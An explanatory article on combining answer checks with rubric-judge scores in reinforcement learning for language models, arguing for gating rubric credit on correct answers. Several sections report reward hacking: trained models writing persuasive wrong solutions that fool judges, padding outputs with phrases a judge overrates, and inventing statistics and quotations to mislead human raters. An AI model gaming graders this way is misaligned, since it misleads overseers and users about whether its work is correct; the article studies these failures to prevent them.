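# Paying rubric credit only for verified correct answers in reinforcement learning

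## Answer checks, rubric judges and how the two scores train a model

Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for improving a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called its reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. When a problem has a known answer, as in most school mathematics, a short program can score a response by comparing its final answer with the known one. When there is no known answer, developers usually have a second language model grade the response against written criteria. Developers increasingly use both methods on the same response. The two scores can disagree, since a response can be clear, thorough and well argued but end in a wrong answer. The developer then has to decide how much reward to give such a response.

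Early reinforcement learning for language models took its reward from a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a later move towards rewards that a fixed function computes from the answer, with DeepSeek's R1 model and the open Tulu 3 recipe as major examples. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rubric rewards extend it to questions that no fixed function can mark.

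### Marking the answer

Suppose a prompt asks a model to write 16/64 in lowest terms and put its final answer in a box. The reference answer is 1/4. In an exact-match check, a program extracts the boxed answer, compares it with "1/4", and returns c = 1 if they match and c = 0 if they don't. A symbolic check accepts any expression equal to the reference, so it would also accept 2/8, which is not in lowest terms. For programming tasks, the check runs the model's code against a set of unit tests.

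The working above the boxed answer does not affect c. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the reward in this form and point out that language models can reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. For example, a model could simplify the fraction above with the well-known mistake of striking out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. This leaves 1/4, which is correct, so c = 1 even though the method is invalid.

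### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sort the criteria into four categories and give each category a weight: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. They phrase pitfalls positively, so that a response collects the weight by avoiding the error. A rubric of this kind for the fraction might read:

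- Essential (1.0): divides numerator and denominator by the same number.
- Important (0.7): explains why the result cannot be reduced further.
- Optional (0.3): checks the result in a second way.
- Pitfall (0.9): does not cancel digits merely because they look alike.

The judge, here a language model, reads the prompt, the response and the rubric, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. The judge's score q is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response satisfies:

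$$q = \frac{\sum_j v_j b_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the weight of criterion j, and $b_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. The weights above add up to 2.9. A response that meets everything except the Optional criterion collects 2.6, so q = 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90.

The formula is still standard. For example, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses it to train a model for clinical questioning. Some developers calculate the score differently. In the medical training runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), faults have negative weights, so each fault the judge finds lowers the score.

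Real rubrics are longer than four lines. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, and other language models wrote them using reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric gives credit for calculating 780 mEq, for recommending the much smaller safe starting dose of about 150 mEq, and for explaining why the two differ. An exact-match check could grade only the 150 mEq answer.

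Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. This method did best in their experiments, beating a judge with no rubric by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The exact weights seem to matter less than one might expect. A model trained without the rubric's category labels scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% with the full rubric and 34.9% with only the Essential criteria.

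Each value of q comes from a particular judge, and the choice of judge matters a good deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubric datasets with five different judges, and the results varied substantially depending on the judge alone.

### From scores to a training update

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn rewards into changes in the model. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate the reward to expect from a response. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, which roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

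It works like this. For each prompt, the current model samples a group of G responses. Each response gets a reward $R_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. In the basic version every token of a response carries the same advantage, so a correct step inside a failing response goes down along with the mistake.

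Suppose the model samples four responses to the fraction problem, and the developer trains on one of the two scores alone.

| Response | Final answer | c | q | Advantage if R = c | Advantage if R = q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides both numbers by 16 and explains why 1/4 is final | 1/4 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.58 | +0.96 |
| B: cancels the 6s | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.36 |
| C: same method and explanation as A, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.73 | +0.96 |
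| D: gives the answer with no working | 1/4 | 1 | 0.31 | +0.58 | −0.56 |

Training with the answer check alone makes cancelling the 6s more likely exactly as fast as proper division. With the judge alone, response C gains as much as response A, because C is persuasive enough to get a high judge score even though it fails the answer check.

When the reward is just c, the advantages depend only on the fraction p of the group that is correct. Each correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as correct responses become rarer, and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large training stage with 16 responses per prompt. If one of the 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, while the other fifteen get −0.26 each.

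A group of responses with equal rewards does not train the model. If all four responses answer 1/4, the check returns 1, 1, 1, 1, and every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0, and implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The same happens with 0, 0, 0, 0. In both cases, the developer has still spent compute on the samples. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this more favorably, as a natural curriculum in which learning concentrates on prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

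Judge scores rarely tie across a whole group, so including q in the reward can let the model learn from groups in which the answer check rates every response the same. These include groups where every answer is wrong, and learning from those has drawbacks as well as benefits. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. In a group of two with rewards of 0.90 and 0.92, the advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be with rewards of 0 and 1. In such groups, a slight difference in judge scores therefore produces advantages as large as those between a right and a wrong answer. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, uses this division for reasoning tasks but only subtracts the mean when training the model to carry out long tasks as an agent.

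### Why developers want both scores

One could reply to the table that the answer check doesn't need help, because bad reasoning loses out in the long run anyway. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer and β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and let $p_s$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning. In a large group with mixed results, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned response is

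$$\frac{(1-p_s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β. So the check does favour good reasoning on average, without a judge ever looking at it.

The result holds, but it depends on the gap between α and β. That gap is small on yes/no questions, because a poor argument reaches the right answer about half the time. The theorem also does not cover clarity. Wen and colleagues quote DeepSeek's observation that R1-Zero, an early model, did remarkably well on competition mathematics but suffered from "poor readability and language mixing". Developers of ordinary assistants meet the same limit. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an in-house company model whose automatic checks could pass an incomplete or unhelpful response. Its developers added a penalty for responses that passed the checks but that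 a trained reward model scored below a baseline for the prompt. Of the combinations they tried, this one gave the most consistent gains in following instructions.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, call these tasks partially verifiable. For example, a program can check the final answer to a question about a chart, but the model's reading of the chart and its reasoning steps need to be marked another way.

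A rubric judge's scores carry information about correctness, but they are not reliable enough to replace the answer check. In a sample of 100 responses in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), those with correct answers satisfied 74.2% of the positive rubric items and those with wrong answers satisfied 24.7%, which is still substantial credit for a wrong answer. Judges also tend to be generous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues had mathematicians and language models grade the same university-level proofs. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of them, while the human experts passed 67.7%. Some judges gave credit for persuasive language with no sound logic behind it.

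Training makes this worse, because the model learns what the judge wrongly gives credit for. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with the rather weak GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 25 training steps, they compared the judge's verdicts with those of three much stronger models. Of the credit the model had just begun to earn, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not climb, but it still stayed between 15% and 21%.

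The errors also tend to repeat rather than average out. The judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* agreed with itself 98.3% of the time when it graded the same responses repeatedly. Such consistency helps with measurement and training, but a model can also learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because the judge scored them higher.

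### Three ways to combine them

Let w be the rubric weight, the share of the maximum reward that depends on the judge.

- Additive mixing sets the reward to R = (1 − w)c + wq, so the judge's score earns reward whether or not the answer is correct.
- A hard gate pays the judge's share only when c = 1.
- Tie-breaking uses judge scores only to order responses that the answer check rates the same.

Current methods use both adding and gating. *Qwen-AgentWorld* adds a five-part rubric score and a pass-or-fail check, weighted 9 to 1 (w = 0.9), on the part of its data that has a check. *StructReward* (2026) uses a gate for reasoning about images. A correct answer earns 0.25 plus 0.75 times a score for matching the steps of a reference solution, and a wrong answer earns neither. The step-matching score replaces a judge's rating, but the arithmetic is the same. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a gate to train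 judges. A judge that picks the right response earns at least 1, plus a bonus for the quality of its assessment, and one that picks the wrong response in the proper format earns 0. *GLM-5* combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model in its general training so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

Some projects use both kinds of reward but never on the same response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work by Chen and colleagues that used answer checks on closed-form problems and rubrics on open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. Designers have to decide how much reward a well-argued wrong answer should get only when a response receives both scores. The case for gating then depends on whether it stops persuasive wrong answers from earning reward, and on how much it hinders learning on hard problems,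 where most or all of the sampled answers are wrong.

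## Adding the scores: how a wrong answer earns reward

The simplest way to use both scores is to add them, with R = (1 − w)c + wq. A wrong answer, with c = 0, then earns wq. This is harmful if it puts the wrong answer above a correct one, and it can be harmful even when the correct answer still scores higher.

### When a wrong answer outranks a correct one

Take one correct and one wrong response to the same prompt. The correct one earns $(1-w) + wq_{\text{correct}}$ and the wrong one earns $wq_{\text{wrong}}$, so the wrong one comes out ahead only if

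$$w(q_{\text{wrong}} - q_{\text{correct}}) > 1 - w$$

Judge scores lie between 0 and 1, so the left side can't exceed w. If w is at most 1/2, then 1 − w is at least as large as w, and the inequality never holds. At w = 1/2, a wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one, and only if the judge gives the wrong answer 1 and the correct answer 0. As w rises above 1/2, the gap in judge scores needed for a wrong answer to earn more than a correct one shrinks quickly.

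| Rubric weight w | Gap in judge scores above which the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 (impossible) |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |

Some developers use weights like the one in the last row. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, weights its rubric score and its check 9 to 1. A gap of 0.11 is less than the value of one criterion in a rubric with eight equally weighted criteria, where each is worth 0.125. If the judge rates two responses alike on seven criteria and wrongly favours the incorrect response on the eighth, the incorrect response gets the higher reward.

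So a cautious developer would keep w at or below 1/2. Unfortunately, that only fixes the ranking.

### A lower-ranked answer can still gain

GRPO reinforces every response that scores above the group's mean, not just the best one. Suppose the model samples four responses to a problem it usually gets wrong, and the developer has set w = 0.5.

| Response | c | q | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if R = c |
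|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | +1.38 | +1.73 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.53 | −0.58 |
| Poor and wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.95 | −0.58 |
| Poor and wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.95 | −0.58 |

The correct answer earns the highest reward. But the persuasive wrong answer earns 0.45, above the mean of 0.325, so the update makes it more likely. With the answer check alone, the update would have made it less likely.

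The general condition follows from comparing $wq_i$, the reward of a wrong response, with the mean. Let p be the fraction of the group that is correct and $\bar{q}$ the group's mean judge score. A wrong response has a positive advantage when

$$q_i - \bar{q} > \frac{1-w}{w}\,p$$

In the example, the persuasive wrong answer's judge score is 0.5 above the mean, and the right side is only 0.25. Lowering w to 1/3 would raise the right side to 0.5 and reduce this response's advantage to zero.

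That fix works only for this group, because the bar also depends on p. Suppose the developer samples 16 responses instead, and the twelve extra ones are all wrong, with judge scores of 0.2. The persuasive wrong answer's advantage then rises from +0.53 to +1.92 at w = 0.5, and it is still +1.00 at w = 1/3. On harder problems, a wrong answer can therefore get a positive advantage while being less persuasive.

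A worked example in a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows how a solution's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Four solutions earn 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the one with half credit gets an advantage of −0.30. If the last solution earns 0 instead of 1, the half-credit solution's advantage becomes +0.30, although the solution itself has not changed.

A low enough weight w prevents wrong responses from gaining in any group with at least one correct answer. In the worst case, one wrong response has a judge score of 1 and every other response, including the only correct one, has a judge score of 0. For a group of G responses, this requires w ≤ 1/G, or about 0.06 for a group of 16. This limit doesn't help when every response is wrong (p = 0), because any response with an above-average judge score still gains, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w.

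If the model keeps sampling correct answers to the same problem, the harm from giving a wrong answer a positive advantage should be temporary. The correct responses gain probability faster, the mean reward climbs past 0.45, and the persuasive wrong answer starts to lose probability. But each update also changes how the model writes on other problems. On problems the model can't yet solve, a more persuasive style may be the only way to earn more reward.

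### The judge's real influence differs from w

The weight w is also a poor guide to how strongly the judge's score steers training. When a developer sums several rewards and GRPO standardises the total, the reward that varies most within the group dominates the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that in large groups the correlation between one component of the reward and the advantage is

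$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation, σ is that of the total reward, and $X_i$ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$.

For an answer check, the standard deviation before weighting is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 0.5 on a problem where half the group's responses are correct and 0.24 on a harder one where one in 16 is. If the judge's scores are equally spread out on both problems, then at the same w the judge has about twice as much influence relative to the check on the harder problem.

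Ichihara and colleagues also showed this effect when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese. They used two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, the average readability score of one Llama model rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English instead. For example, one output was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability.

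Their remedy is to standardise each reward separately and then add the results. This worked well for translation, where a separate judge preferred the new model's output to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% after ordinary GRPO. It would be a bad remedy for persuasive wrong answers, though, because it gives the two scores equal influence, which makes sense only if the developer trusts them equally. In the group of four above, it gives the correct answer +1.39 and the persuasive wrong answer +1.14, a much smaller difference than before.

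*GDPO* (2026), which also standardises rewards separately, warns that if one objective is much easier than the others, a model often optimises for it whatever weights the developer assigned. On a hard mathematics problem, a clear explanation is usually easier to produce than the right answer.

### Judge scores that rise while accuracy falls

The arithmetic applies only if the model produces persuasive wrong answers. Experiments in which a judge supplied the whole reward (w = 1) give an idea of how readily training produces them.

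The most dramatic case is in an appendix to *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduces a combined reward called HERO. The judge was AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics whose raw scores can go far above 1. One run used training problems whose answers a rule-based checker struggles to verify. The mean judge score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps and passed 40 by step 150. Over the same run, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, fell from about 0.75 at step 50 to below 0.2 at step 100 and almost zero at step 150.

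A run on a mixture of easily checked and hard-to-check problems also collapsed, after its accuracy reached about 0.8. But two runs on easily checked problems did not collapse. In one, accuracy rose to about 0.8 and stabilised, and in the other it stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. These two runs weaken the case against addition somewhat, because developers can add an answer check only where answers can be checked, and they can also use that check to notice a collapse. In the main results, the judge-only model trained on hard-to-check problems still gets 79.6% on MATH500, presumably because the figure comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

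The same judge made many mistakes even before any model was trained against it. Tao and colleagues gave it 750 responses to 250 hard-to-check problems. With a lenient cut-off, it accepted 46.4% of the wrong answers. With the strictest cut-off they tried, it still accepted 18.1% and rejected more than a third of the correct answers. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers.

In actual training groups, the judge usually ranked responses well. The median AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.92. In 13.7% of groups, however, the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to chance. Adding this judge's scores to the answer check gave worse results than HERO at all three weights tested.

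Reward hacking can also occur on problems whose answers are easy to check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of yes votes. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement. As training went on, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the reward came from an answer check instead, the same model's accuracy peaked at 77.3%. With an even weaker judge, accuracy began to decline sooner.

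This judge's only task was to assess correctness, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by removing style from the rubric. In an additive reward, the answer check would counteract the incentive the judge creates, and these runs show how strong an incentive it may have to outweigh.

### People as judges

The best-known evidence on persuasive wrong answers comes from human judges, and it looks weaker now than when it was published. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and to argue for its choice. The reward came from a model of human preferences. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

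With a general-purpose reward model, training raised people's approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. In a programming experiment that rewarded passing the two simplest unit tests, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

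The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. On the story questions, they invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing, and stopped contradicting themselves mid-argument. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that people thought to try. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often with their remaining errors. This gives some support to making the answer check dominate the reward.

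Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the work and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward model's input left out the story entirely. On those questions, neither the model nor the reward model had the text needed to identify the right answer, so training could improve only the argument. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

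Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a newer model and gave the full story to both the model and its judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result. They tested only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the human study. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the original authors defended their design, pointing out that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that people often don't have time to read the source.

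Both sides agree that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports misaligned behaviour in models trained for persuasion alone, with no instruction to misbehave. The two sides disagree about how often ordinary training has this effect, and the large numbers from 2024 are not a good guide to that. The repaired experiment suggests that hard problems are the ones to worry about. Being right is a good way to earn reward when the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, but on a hard problem one or both of those conditions may fail.

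### Two attempts at combining the scores

One early attempt to add a judge's score to an answer check was discouraging. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the open training recipe that popularised verifiable rewards, the developers trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and gave it 10 points for a correct answer. In one set of runs, they also added a general reward model's score. They compared the two versions at six strengths of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

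The answer check alone did better on GSM8K than the check combined with scores from the reward model (RM). Adding those scores also made the results noisier, especially the average over other benchmarks. The developers advise against it in a heading, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM". They did use the reward model as the starting point for the network that PPO trains to predict rewards, which gave the best results of the options they tried.

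This result is now mostly of historical interest. The reward model judged general helpfulness, without a rubric for each problem. The developers did not put its score and the answer check's score on a common scale, and they tested the combination on only one easy task. The result shows that adding whatever judge is available to a good answer check can make things worse. It is little evidence about a careful rubric with a modest weight.

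*Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 workshop paper on logical reasoning, divides the reward much more finely, into five separately weighted criteria. Programs can score three of them: whether the answer is correct, whether each step is valid according to the theorem prover Z3, and whether the response follows the required format. The other two, whether the response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete, need judgement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five reward conditions and tested the resulting models on 166 hard logic questions.

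Training with criteria that a program can verify, each scored as a separate rubric item, produced the most accurate model. It answered 51.8% of the questions correctly, 6.6 percentage points above the baseline. Separate items worked better than merging the same checks into one composite reward. But 6.6 points is only 11 questions on this test, so the ranking of the conditions could easily change with different questions.

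The researchers also found that models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in the quality of their reasoning. Training tended to improve performance on the criteria that programs could verify and worsen it on the softer ones, which the researchers call an "optimization tax". This gives developers a reason to keep a judge in the reward even if the judge doesn't improve accuracy.

### Why developers add the scores anyway

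Adding the scores is easy to implement and leaves only one number to tune. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a weighted sum as the usual form of a reward for reasoning, with terms for the answer, process, format, safety and length. It also notes that the process term may reward plausible but false steps.

It also works well when most of the group is correct. In the fraction problem from earlier, the answer check alone rewarded response B, which cancels the 6s, as much as proper division. With w = 0.5, the advantages become +1.60 for A, which is correct and well explained, +0.08 for D, which gives only the correct answer, −0.71 for B, and −0.97 for C, which uses the right method but makes a mistake in the division. Training now makes B's invalid method less likely, and it still penalises C, though less than before.

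Correcting cases like B is a common motive. *Judge Before Answer* (2025), which trains a model to detect false premises in questions about images, adds a judge's score for reasoning to the usual rewards for answer and format. The judge scores coherence, relevance and whether the steps support the final answer. These criteria are reasonable, but a careful argument for a wrong answer can also meet them.

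Another advantage is that the model can learn something from every sample. Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* for using rubric scores as partial credit. They built rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge could consult source material that the model being trained never saw, which should make the judge harder to fool. Partial credit is most attractive on hard problems, where an answer check would return mostly zeros. However, the judge has to score every response to every prompt, and these calls take up most of the training time, according to *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), another version of the same work.

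The most principled argument for addition is that good work deserves some credit even if it ends in a slip. *Rubric as Reward* criticises undivided rewards for giving the same signal to a correct answer with flawed reasoning and to valid reasoning that ends in the wrong answer. An answer check alone gives the valid reasoning no credit. Response C's method is sound, for example, and a teacher would probably give it most of the marks. A model that often reasons this way is close to getting the answer right.

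But C and the persuasive wrong answer in the harder group both have a judge score of 0.90, so addition gives each a reward of 0.45. To reward honest mistakes without also rewarding persuasive wrong answers, a developer would need information that neither c nor q contains.

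## Paying rubric credit only when the answer is correct

A hard gate makes no attempt to tell honest mistakes from persuasive wrong answers. It gives neither any credit:

$$R = (1-w)c + wcq = c\,(1-w+wq)$$

The only difference from additive mixing is the extra c in the second term.

### From the answer check to the advantage

For each prompt, the training program goes through four steps:

1. It runs the answer check on every response in the group.
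2. It sends the responses that pass to the judge and gives the others a reward of 0.
3. It gives each passing response 1 − w for its answer, plus w times its judge score.
4. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, as before.

Here is the earlier group from a hard problem, with w = 0.5 under both schemes.

| Response | c | q | Reward, added | Advantage, added | Reward, gated | Advantage, gated |
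|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | +1.38 | 0.65 | +1.73 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Poor and wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Poor and wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.58 |

The persuasive wrong answer now loses probability, just like the two poor ones. The gated advantages are the same as those from the answer check alone. The judge's score has no effect in any group with exactly one correct response, because every other reward is zero and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the nonzero reward.

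The judge starts to matter when at least two responses are correct. In the fraction problem, with w = 0.5, the gate gives advantages of +1.23 to A (correct and well explained), +0.37 to D (the bare answer), −0.08 to B (which cancels the 6s) and −1.53 to C (the sound method with a slip). When the developer added the scores, B got −0.71 and C got −0.97, so the gate penalizes C more and B much less. B ends up near the group's mean because it gets 0.50 for its answer alone, while C's zero pulls the mean down to 0.53. A gate is therefore less useful to a developer who added the judge mainly to discourage methods like B's, at least in groups that also contain wrong answers.

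The gate can also save money by reducing the number of judge calls. If only one of 16 responses is correct, the program needs one call instead of 16, and it could skip that one too, since the score can't change the advantages. Judge calls took up most of the training time in Ranasinghe and colleagues' additive runs, so the gate could save a lot on hard problems. It would save little on easy problems, where nearly every response passes.

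### What the formula guarantees

When a response fails the check, c = 0 and the formula gives R = 0 for every judge score q between 0 and 1, so the response gets no credit from the judge.

A correct response earns at least 1 − w, even if the judge gives it 0, and a wrong response earns 0. So whenever w is below 1, every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. Additive mixing guarantees this ranking only when w is below 1/2. With a gate, the ranking still holds at w = 0.9, though the margin may be as small as 0.1. At w = 1 the reward is just cq, so a correct response with a judge score of 0 ties with the wrong ones.

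The gate also stops wrong answers from gaining probability, as they could under addition even at a low weight. A wrong response's advantage is now

$$A_i = \frac{0 - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

which is negative whenever the group contains a correct response. Neither a higher judge score nor a larger number of wrong responses can make it positive.

Correct responses can lose probability, as B does, but only when the fraction of correct responses in the group, p, exceeds 1 − w. A correct response earns at least 1 − w, and the group's mean reward is at most p because no reward exceeds 1. At w = 0.5, the update never lowers the probability of a correct response when at most half the group's responses are correct.

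The assumption about the judge's range matters because some reward models give negative scores. At w = 0.5, a correct response with q = −3 would earn 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, less than a wrong response would. A developer has to rescale such scores before gating them.

The formula leaves other problems unsolved. Among correct responses, the judge's score counts in full, so a model can still raise its reward by padding a correct answer with whatever the judge overrates. If every response in the group is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. And because c is only the check's verdict, a wrong answer that passes the check also gets the judge's credit.

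A mistaken verdict is a real risk when c itself comes from a language model. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained models on three-part mathematics problems whose last part is usually a proof. A proof has no final answer to match, so a language model compares it with a human-written solution and decides whether it is valid. The judge also rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. With r for this rating, a valid proof earns

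$$0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ r/4)$$

and an invalid one earns 0. Since the lowest rating is 1, any proof the judge accepts gets at least 0.7. Tu and colleagues added the gate because a model can copy out the claim it is supposed to prove and fill the gap with invalid steps. In a version without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses had a reasoning rating of 3 or more. The gate stops those ratings from earning reward, but only for proofs that the judge correctly rejects.

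### Format rewards and group scaling

Published designs rarely use the bare formula. One common addition is a separate reward for format, which makes it easier for a program to find the answer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, train models to write code with

$$R = f + c + cq$$

where f is 1 if the response has the required layout, c is 1 if the program passes every test, and q comes from a reward model that they trained on better and worse versions of the same reasoning. A wrong program in the right format earns 1, and a correct one earns between 2 and 3. A wrong response can therefore get a positive advantage if the rest of its group is badly formatted, but its reasoning score doesn't help it.

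*StructReward* sets the format reward at 0.10 and gives at least 0.25 for a correct answer. It also raises the credit for matching steps by 15% if the last step agrees with the final answer. Altogether, about 71% of the maximum reward depends on step matching. If the developers added that credit whether or not the answer was correct, a wrong answer with good steps could easily score higher than a correct answer with poor ones.

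*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies a hard gate with w = 0.3 to agents that answer questions by searching the web. The rubric lists the facts that a question depends on. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, cites pages that support it, and connects it to the final answer.

Before applying the gate, they divide each rubric score by the highest in the group, which may belong to a wrong answer. Suppose two correct responses have rubric scores of 0.3 and 0.6. If 0.6 is the highest score in the group, the responses earn 0.85 and 1.00. If a wrong response scores 0.9, they earn 0.80 and 0.90. The wrong response earns nothing, but it narrows the gap between the correct ones from 0.15 to 0.10. This scaling also requires a rubric score for every response, so the program can't save judge calls by skipping the wrong ones.

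### Gates that open part of the way

Answers to many tasks can be partly correct. For example, a program may pass nine tests out of ten, and a developer then has to decide how many tests it must pass to count as correct.

*GDPO* describes a gate that counts a secondary reward only if the primary score is at least a threshold t. In its experiments, the secondary reward is for staying within a length limit. A response gets this reward on mathematics problems only if its answer is correct, and on programming problems only if its code passes every test, which makes the gate a hard one. If the threshold were lower, some wrong programs would get the full length reward. The programming runs with three rewards also include an ungated reward for code that runs without errors, which a wrong program can get.

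A soft gate multiplies the judge's score by the degree of success. Fan and colleagues tried one for comparison, replacing cq with the pass rate times q. Suppose a program passes nine of its ten tests and the judge gives its reasoning 0.9. The judge's contribution, before any weighting, depends on the gate:

| Rule | Multiplier on q | Credit from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | 0.90 |
| Threshold at 80% of tests | 1 | 0.90 |
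| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hard gate, or threshold at 100% | 0 | 0 |

So a soft gate takes away only a tenth of the credit. This matters because many wrong programs pass most of their tests. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model's code for recognising perfect squares doesn't handle negative numbers, so it passes the basic tests but fails the more thorough ones.

Suppose this program is in the group of four, and test results replace the single answer check. The format reward is the same for all four, so it is left out here. The correct but terse program earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.30, and the persuasive wrong one earns 0.81. If the two poor programs pass no tests, they earn 0. The advantages are +1.39, +0.51, −0.95 and −0.95, almost the same as under addition. The correct program still ranks first, because a wrong one can't reach 1 under this formula, but training again makes the persuasive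 wrong program more likely.

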